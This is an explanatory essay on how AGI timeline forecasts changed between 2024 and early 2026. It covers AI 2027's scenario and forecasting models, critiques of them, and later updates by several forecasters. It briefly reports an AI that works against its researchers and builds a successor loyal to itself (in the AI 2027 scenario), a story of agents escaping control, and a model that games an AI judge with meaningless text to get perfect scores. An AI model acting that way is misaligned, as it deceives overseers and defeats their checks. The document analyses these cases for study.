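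Todd then extended the trend in METR's time horizon, which had reached just under an hour by early 2025, and concluded that by the end of 2028 AI would manage tasks lasting several weeks. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, one hour in March 2025 grows to about 86 hours by the end of 2028, or two working weeks. If it doubles every four months, it grows to about 2,400 hours, more than a working year. Todd noted that growth had been faster over the previous year, perhaps because of reasoning models, but he could not know whether that pace would continue.

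He chose 2030 because of the limits on growth. He expected companies to be able to afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and electricity and chip production would become serious constraints. Finding enough new researchers would also become harder. If AI could contribute substantially to AI research before then, progress might continue or accelerate. Otherwise it would probably slow.

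Todd thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate for the faster one varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". He was mainly forecasting AI that could contribute to AI research. He expected it to take longer to develop AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than people. His article therefore supports taking 2030 seriously, but gives much less support to a date as early as 2027.

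### Two forecasters' records

The AI Futures Project lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's reasons alongside their median forecasts for AGI, which helps check how much o1 and o3 mattered.

| Date | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 2027 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2032 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | | 2028 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |

Lifland's median AGI forecast moved seven years earlier in fifteen months, but three of those years came before OpenAI released o1. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He says he moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024 because an early version of the project's timelines model predicted shorter timelines than he expected, and because RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed. In April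 2025 he moved to 2031 after two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something, and he added a year to reach AGI.

Lifland does not mention o1 or o3 in either explanation. They may have influenced him indirectly, since one of the agents that did well on RE-Bench used o1, and faster progress on benchmarks affects any forecast that extrapolates the trend. But another of those agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

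Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since December 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028 and said the main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The argument starts from the date when AI will reach top scores on a benchmark, then adds an estimate of the time needed to close the remaining gaps to a real superhuman coder. Todd wrote in a note that RE-Bench had led Kokotajlo to shorten his timelines. Kokotajlo may have shortened some part of his forecast, but his recorded median did not move earlier at any point in 2024 or early 2025.

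Work on the same model helped move Lifland's date earlier and Kokotajlo's later. The gap between their dates shrank from eight years in mid-2024 to three by April 2025. The two colleagues seem to have converged more by working through a shared argument than by reacting to o3. Someone who already expected AGI in 2027 may also have expected a breakthrough of about this size, so its arrival would have given him little reason to change his date.

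### Those who kept long timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, still expected AGI to take decades. 80,000 Hours calls Erdil's essay *The case for multidecade AI timelines* probably the most influential argument against AGI arriving soon, and the two discussed its ideas on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Erdil does expect AI to transform the economy eventually. In another podcast debate early that year, he gave a median of about 35 years until economic growth first exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years running.

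The two camps are partly forecasting different things, since economic growth is a later milestone than automated coding, but that can't explain a thirty-year gap. Someone who expects automated AI research around 2030 and a growth boom around 2060 must believe that the rest of the economy will hold back highly capable AI for a generation. Todd, by contrast, thought automating AI research could bring a century of scientific progress in under a decade.

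In Todd's version of the strongest case for longer timelines, AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks and keeps breaking benchmark records, but stays poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. Such work cannot be checked quickly, so AI learns it poorly through reinforcement learning, and the internet contains few examples of it. Since most professional jobs consist largely of this work, AI remains a tool, revenue disappoints, and companies cannot justify training runs costing more than $10 billion. Progress then slows sharply after about 2028.

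His main answer was the trend METR found of AI completing longer and longer tasks. He added that people can usually divide a long task into short ones. But METR's tasks are easy to check, so someone could accept all of its data and still agree with Erdil's dates.

### Crowds or specialists?

After the o3 announcement, people who followed AI forecasts also disagreed about whose reaction to trust. The Metaculus median had barely moved by the start of 2025. Some people argued that the small early changes on Metaculus and Manifold meant little and that it was better to watch individuals who had thought about AI progress for years, such as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI timeline forecasts, said she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, who understood the same conceptual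 arguments as she did and had far more practical experience with the newest systems.

Others pointed to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which superforecasters did better than professional intelligence analysts, though that comparison is disputed. It may also not carry over to AGI. Forecasters of elections and wars can draw on many similar past events and soon learn whether they were right, but AGI has no past cases, and a forecaster may wait decades for the result. Knowing how the systems work should therefore count for more.

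However, the specialists' views were not independent. They worked together, read each other's posts and sometimes built forecasting models jointly. In 2021 Lifland had discounted short timelines because people who go into AI and AI safety are already inclined to believe in them. Three years later, by his own account, he moved his median earlier partly because he was spending time with such people. Agreement among ten specialists after o3 was therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would have been.

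## How did AI 2027 turn faster AI progress into a dated scenario?

In April 2025 some of these specialists, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they started from the present day, asked themselves what would happen next, and scrapped the draft many times until they had a version they found plausible.

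The authors had roughly settled on the dates in *AI 2027* before they saw METR's time-horizon graph, which people now associate with the scenario. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI 2027*, one of the authors wrote that they had mostly finished the story before METR published the graph. The forecasting models published with the scenario were therefore mainly an attempt to justify its dates, as Lifland later acknowledged.

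Kokotajlo had also written a similar piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it got many things wrong but predicted chain-of-thought reasoning and inference scaling more than a year before ChatGPT, so reasoning models probably did not surprise him.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, the agents of 2025 can take instructions through a chat program and change code on their own, but they often bungle tasks. OpenBrain builds enormous datacentres and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so OpenBrain makes as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to train and run models, as opposed to using more computing power.

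| Date in the story | Event | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes the first superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI overtakes the best humans at AI research | 25 |
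| September 2027 | OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 | 50 |

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the race that follows makes OpenBrain and the American government reluctant to slow down. In the autumn, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds a system it can trust. Both endings reach superintelligence soon afterwards, so the choice affects safety much more than the forecast dates.

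### Training on long tasks and AI-written data

Starting in January 2027, OpenBrain relies most heavily on reinforcement learning. It trains Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updates the model every day with data that the previous day's version produced. It also has its models write large amounts of training data, which it grades and filters, much as DeepSeek did for R1. For long tasks, it pays people to record themselves working, which costs about $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour.

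Agent-3 depends on iterated distillation and amplification, essentially the cycle Todd described, in which each new model learns from the answers the previous one reached by thinking for longer. OpenBrain also lets the models use tools and consult other copies, and it keeps only the best answers. Developers had already used early versions of the method on mathematics and coding problems, where a computer can tell which answers are best. AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 the models can also judge more subjective work well enough for OpenBrain to use the method on many other tasks.

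Erdil and others with long timelines would reject that assumption. AI 2027 partly reflects their concern, since research taste is hard to train in its story because feedback is slower and data scarcer. OpenBrain gets round this by automating coding first. Agent-3 then builds training exercises in which a thousand copies work together on a research problem and receive a score for the result. If reinforcement learning stayed limited to work that a computer can quickly check, OpenBrain might still get an excellent coder in 2027, but the later steps would probably take much longer. Some readers predicted that a system trained like Agent-2 would lack even the abilities it has in the scenario in January 2027.

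### Computing power and faster research

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how a leading company would divide its computing power. To show roughly how much computation this reinforcement learning would need, the table combines Dean's figures for total computation, the share spent on training runs, and the part of those runs that goes to post-training. Post-training is everything after pretraining, which Dean describes as mostly reinforcement learning for reasoning and agency. The unit is 10²⁷ FLOP, or a thousand trillion trillion arithmetic operations.

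| Year | All computation | Post-training runs | Post-training as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 2026 | 40 | 9.6 | 24% |
| 2027 | 115 | 25.5 | 22% |

Post-training computation grows about 64-fold in three years, almost entirely because the company has 46 times more computing power. The share that goes to post-training barely changes. Todd, by contrast, thought companies could quickly scale up reinforcement learning because they were using so little computing power for it. Dean thought OpenAI had already used about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two and a half months on reinforcement learning in 2024. He called this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and the companies don't publish the figures needed to check it.

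The scenario depends on computing power continuing to grow quickly. Dean expected the total performance of the world's AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and the leading company's supply to grow about 40-fold because it would also take a larger share. He expected that company to spend about $100 billion on computing in 2027 and to earn about $140 billion. A large fall in customer demand or chip production would slow Agent-2 and every later step in the scenario.

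Research done by AI matters even more in the last nine months of the story. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If AI multiplies only the algorithmic half by m, then

overall speed-up ≈ (m + 1) ÷ 2.

A multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times faster, and a multiplier of 50 makes it about 25 times faster. To date each milestone after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then divided by the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people four years takes less than five months at ten times the speed and two years at twice the speed.

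AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, which is like having 15 million researchers. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run enough experiments.

The authors considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier ones mostly extend existing trends. They thought the 2027 events could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, those events would last until the end of 2031.

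### Extending the time horizon

The first of the two forecasting models behind the superhuman coder date starts from METR's March 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but the faster recent pace is based on only a few AI models released since 2024. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

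METR's task lengths depend on the people it paid to do the tasks. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. These people were competent, but they weren't always experts in the task and often didn't know the codebase. An AI could therefore complete METR's one-hour tasks and still be less help at a company than an engineer who has worked there for years.

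METR also compared success rates on tidy and messier tasks. For tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks was about 10%, reached by o1 in December 2024. Another model had passed that rate on tidy tasks seven months earlier. For shorter tasks, the gap between tidy and messy tasks was 15 months.

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard researcher who also worked part-time at METR, used these results to forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers.

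Their first model, "time horizon extension", has five steps:

1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 working years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Choose a doubling time. Both used a median of four and a half months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent trends.
4. Decide whether each doubling takes as long as the previous one.
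5. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about one month because companies have better models than the public, and speed up progress as AI begins to help with research.

The computer repeats this thousands of times with different values drawn from very wide ranges that the forecasters chose. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon needed ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks were realistic and METR's human workers were the best available. He raised the estimate to 10 years because METR's tasks leave out many of the difficulties of real work.

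### What happens if each doubling is faster

Step 4 attracted the most criticism. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is superexponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

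T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

Suppose an AI has a one-hour horizon and its next doubling takes four and a half months. This is how long it would take to reach longer horizons:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 33 months | 24 months | 46 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 49 months | 31 months | 83 months |
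| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 14.3 | 64 months | 35 months | 131 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months | Never |

With shrinking doubling times, the AI's horizon grows from one year to ten years in about four months and becomes infinite after 45 months. The forecast date on this curve therefore hardly depends on how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs. With a constant doubling time, the same tenfold increase takes 15 months.

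Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting such growth. The first was that the doubling time seemed to have shortened since 2024. The second was that, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills needed for two months. They were unsure whether this holds for AI, which until then had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. The faster trend could also be a temporary result of companies starting to train models for long tasks, the same uncertainty that the first reasoning models raised.

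The AI Futures Project knew that critics accused it of relying too much on extending lines on graphs. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, it conceded that a straight line is a good starting point for a forecast.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland placed much more weight on the second model, which starts from METR's RE-Bench. He and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score 1.5 on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, which would beat about 95% of the human attempts. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6.

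AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put the date in 2026. Each forecaster then chose their own range, using the curve only as a guide. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

An AI that does well on RE-Bench would still be far from a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks last only hours, involve little existing code and let the AI check its score at any time. The forecasters listed the differences and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to overcome each one. FutureSearch gave its own estimates.

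| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The sums are rough, because each estimate has a long tail of much larger values. The model then shortens the total, because AI increasingly speeds up research along the way. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when the authors expected companies to find it harder to keep increasing investment.

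The forecasters disagreed most about how AI would handle work without ready-made tests. Jurkovic thought it plausible that reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks would generalise well to other work. Lifland admitted that progress on checkable benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, but its effects on real work had been smaller than he expected. FutureSearch expected AI to struggle with the unclear and changing goals of the many people involved in a real project.

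In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected to the method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were much more clearly far from superhuman coding than RE-Bench is. The forecasters had added time for unknown gaps, but nobody can know whether three or fifteen months is enough.

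### The dates at publication

The models and the forecasters' own judgement gave these median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Both models had 2027 as one of the most likely years for this, but in their overall judgement, none of these forecasters thought a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive by then. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050.

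FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that its overall date was about a year later than its model's because the two models leave out possible delays. Governments might intervene, a war or other crisis might disrupt the industry, and leading companies might stumble or not focus fully on superhuman coders.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal (2025) published the most detailed criticism of the models, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He checked the roughly 300 lines of code and corresponded with the authors, whom he found open to criticism. Much of his critique concerned the superexponential curve. He argued that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or fits past data well.

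The curve is odd because the AI's starting horizon has little effect on the arrival date. With shrinking doubling times, an AI that starts at 15 minutes needs about 37 months to reach a horizon of 10 working years. An AI that starts at one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, needs about 42 months, only five months more. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be 44 months.

Past data give the curve mixed support. The curve implies about nine doublings in the six years before March 2025, compared with about ten at METR's seven-month average. For the last of those years, it implies a doubling time of more than five months, while METR measured about four. A constant trend also fails to match both periods, and there are too few models to distinguish between the two curves.

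Lifland argued that someone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should also assign a lower chance to superexponential growth, in which doublings are already speeding up. In an update dated 7 May 2025, he replaced the fixed 45% chance of such growth with one that starts lower and rises as the horizon grows. The update also accounted better for diminishing returns, which lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps research. This change affected the dates more than the first.

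Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks model. He credited the changes to suggestions from Peter Johnson. In June titotal wrote that the new version dealt with some of his objections but that most still stood.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged more errors. The most important was a bug in how the code sped up research. In their example, AI should make algorithmic progress 1.87 times faster halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times faster. The bug had made the median forecast about nine months earlier. They also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That month the project replaced both models with a new one.

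Lifland still defended publishing the model, arguing that it let people see where the dates came from, find mistakes and build something better. He called it the "least bad" model available and asked critics which alternative they preferred.

Other commentators were split. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* put the chance of superexponential growth at about zero, an estimate its author made before reading the critique. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but found that he demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

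titotal's objections give good reason not to treat the models' output as independent evidence for 2027, since the most important settings are the forecasters' own guesses. They are weaker evidence that the dates are badly wrong. With a constant doubling time, no speed-up from AI research and every other input at its median, Jurkovic's numbers give a superhuman coder in early 2029 and Lifland's give mid-2031. Those dates are two to four years later than the scenario's, but still much earlier than the ones Erdil or most surveyed researchers would give.

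### Two other scenarios

In June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was already calling AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each roughly threefold a year. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", or fixing obvious limitations such as models' inability to use a computer or think for a long time. After AGI, he expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, much as in *AI 2027*. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner treated long thinking as something developers still had to unlock, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors could build on o1 and R1.

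Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. It is also a story about a fictional company that trains increasingly capable agents and loses control of them. Clymer wrote it to show what could go wrong and did not publish a forecasting model to support its dates.

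## Why did forecasters push their dates back during 2025?

In *AI 2027*, reinforcement learning turns an unreliable coding agent into an automated researcher within about a year and a half. Real companies also greatly scaled up this kind of training in 2025, so forecasters could compare the results with their hopes. Between May 2025 and January 2026, many of them moved their dates later, though not all for the same reason.

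### Scaled-up training without a jump

In August, Ryan Greenblatt gave one of the most detailed explanations in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. He thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got their largest training runs to work well. Companies did both, but he saw no very large jump. His projections imply that the best models had a horizon of a little over two hours, about two doublings short of eight.

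Progress had sped up, but not by much:

| Period | Doubling time of the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Historical average | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days |

The 2025 figure includes o3, which OpenAI released to the public in April. Greenblatt thought a one-time gain from o3, followed by growth near the historical average, would fit the data. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

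At that rate, it would be about four years, or mid-2029, before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt's median estimate was that automating research engineering would take about two more years. He then allowed three months to a year and a half for AI to take over the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put the full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

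The doubling time would have to average 96 days to reach the month-long horizon by the start of 2028, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he thought AI was unlikely to close the remaining gaps within a year. He therefore cut his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Progress had been slightly faster than the historical trend, which he thought made it less likely that AI was about to level off, and this partly offset the missing jump. In his post, he mainly argued against very early dates.

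OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and the forecaster Wildeford called it "a small step for intelligence" in *GPT-5*. A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap model rather than an impressive one. He replied in the comments on Redwood Research's post (2025) that most of his update came from elsewhere and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

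### Checkable tasks and everything else

Time horizons measure only tasks with clear results. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put more weight on how models did at other tasks. In a January 2026 episode, he recalled the hope that models trained on mathematics and coding would also improve at messier work. By late 2025 they were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this lack of generalisation had lengthened his own timeline, because generalisation had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

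Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their timelines later "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". Performance is jagged when a model is excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. The Irish Examiner quoted him in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article.

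The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw the companies' own spending as another reason to expect AGI later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described an industry that builds practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use in a future job. He argued that if models were about to learn as people do, this training would soon be pointless, and if they weren't, AGI was not close.

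That leaves out a simpler commercial motive. A company that expects AGI in five years can earn money until then by selling a model that is good at Excel. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than teaching it separately for each customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend too much on skills specific to one company.

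Patel's example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed that they could. But the model would need new training for slides that another laboratory prepares differently, and again for the biologist's next task, while a person can pick up each task from a short explanation.

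### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) had made the broader argument in June, writing that spending over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast had lengthened his timelines. He gave the models five out of ten for rewriting transcripts, choosing clips and helping with essays. The larger problem was that they didn't improve with practice, whereas his human editors noticed what worked and learned what his audience liked.

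A model can adapt within one session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Researchers call the ability to retain such lessons continual learning. Written notes help only partly. Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, summarises long sessions so that it can continue working, but it would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

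Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

He gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- **2028** for an AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts.
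- **2032** for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

He doubted that the tax milestone would come sooner, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before it got feedback on whether it had succeeded. Developers also had no large collection of recorded computer use to train on. And they had taken two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, even though the idea of training on checkable math and coding problems looks simple in hindsight.

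Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel mostly agreed. His median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, with a superhuman coder early that year, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. They disagreed about continual learning, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028. He thought AI that could automate AI research would speed up progress so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the same year.

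Greenblatt, whose own median was about 2032, questioned whether continual learning was such a special obstacle. He argued that people, like AI, learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI was worse at this because it judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each example, but he said researchers were improving both. He thought that in software engineering, models mostly failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans.

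Patel found this order of events very implausible. In December he asked how an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. But current models already do some things well that children can't do, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The stronger objection is that if running a research project depends heavily on knowledge picked up along the way, a model that can't retain that knowledge may remain an assistant.

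By December Patel expected companies to release early forms of continual learning within a year, but human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. As evidence, he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning about $30 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours.

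Patel's forecast also helps explain why modest disappointments pushed median forecasts back by years. He expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training computation fourfold every year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 48% chance by the end of 2030 and 3% a year after that, which puts the median in 2031. If a disappointing year lowers the 48% to 40%, the median moves to 2034.

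### Karpathy's decade

In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that people should expect the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but he thought a company couldn't yet employ one like an intern because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years, an estimate he based on intuition from about fifteen years in AI, during which he had watched many predictions succeed or fail.

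Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy's interview with Patel had sent "shockwaves" through the industry and gave his estimate as "at least a decade". But Karpathy had said about a decade, and he called the remaining problems tractable.

He gave a more specific reason why AI might not speed up its own development soon. While writing nanochat, his small language-model project, he found that agents struggled with code unlike anything written before. They knew standard techniques but couldn't fit them properly into his unusual design. AI research consists largely of writing such code, and he agreed with Patel that this was one reason his timelines were longer than those of people who expect an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*.

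He also thought reinforcement learning was a poor way to learn. The model gets only one grade per attempt, so when an attempt succeeds, training reinforces its mistaken steps along with the useful ones. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

An obvious improvement is to grade each step, but for most work no program can do that automatically. Companies can use another language model as the judge, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one case Karpathy described, the model's scores suddenly became perfect. People who read its answers found that they began sensibly and then turned into strings of meaningless letters, which the judge rated highly. Developers can train the judge to reject that nonsense, but the model will learn to exploit another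 weakness. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000.

This matters for *AI 2027*, which assumed that by 2027 AI could judge subjective work well enough to train other models on it. Karpathy expected researchers to find better methods, though he thought they might need three to five more advances as important as reinforcement learning. His ten-year estimate is much rougher than Greenblatt's calculation, but it doesn't depend on extending METR's trend.

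### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The *AI 2027* authors were changing their own forecasts at the same time. The AI Futures Project lists these medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the *AI 2027* model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with Greenblatt |
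| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |

"Downlift" probably refers to a METR trial published that July, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland's models assumed that AI was already speeding up research a little, so such a result would have been evidence against the models.

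By August, before the project had finished its new model, Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back by about a year and a half of the eventual two and a half years. He said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's post, but they differed on how likely it was that the time horizon would soon grow much faster than the steady trend, with doubling times averaging about half of Greenblatt's 170 days. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%, and Kokotajlo at about 35%.

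The project published the AI Futures Model on 31 December. It replaced the two models behind *AI 2027* with a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it acquires research taste and takes over choosing experiments too. In the third, AI researchers build better AI researchers, and the simulation estimates how fast that process runs. In all three stages, progress depends on the company's computing power and how much research it gets done, and AI does a growing share of that research.

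According to the AI Futures Project, this model gives dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, "in significant part" because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The effect of this assumption is easy to see in a simplified form:

months to wait = months at today's pace ÷ average speed-up.

If full automation is 60 months away at today's pace, it would take 40 months with an average speed-up of 1.5 and about 55 months with an average speed-up of 1.1.

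Diminishing returns are one reason to expect a small speed-up, because researchers make the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. If AI tools let a company do 50% more research but the next improvement needs 50% more research than the last, the company progresses no faster. 80,000 Hours notes that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code might only be keeping up its old pace. It attributes one to two years of the change in the project's timelines to this factor.

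The forecasters' own medians for coding moved much less than the model's dates. Lifland had already forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, later than the dates from either old model, and in January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. The new model's later results mostly reflected doubts he already held.

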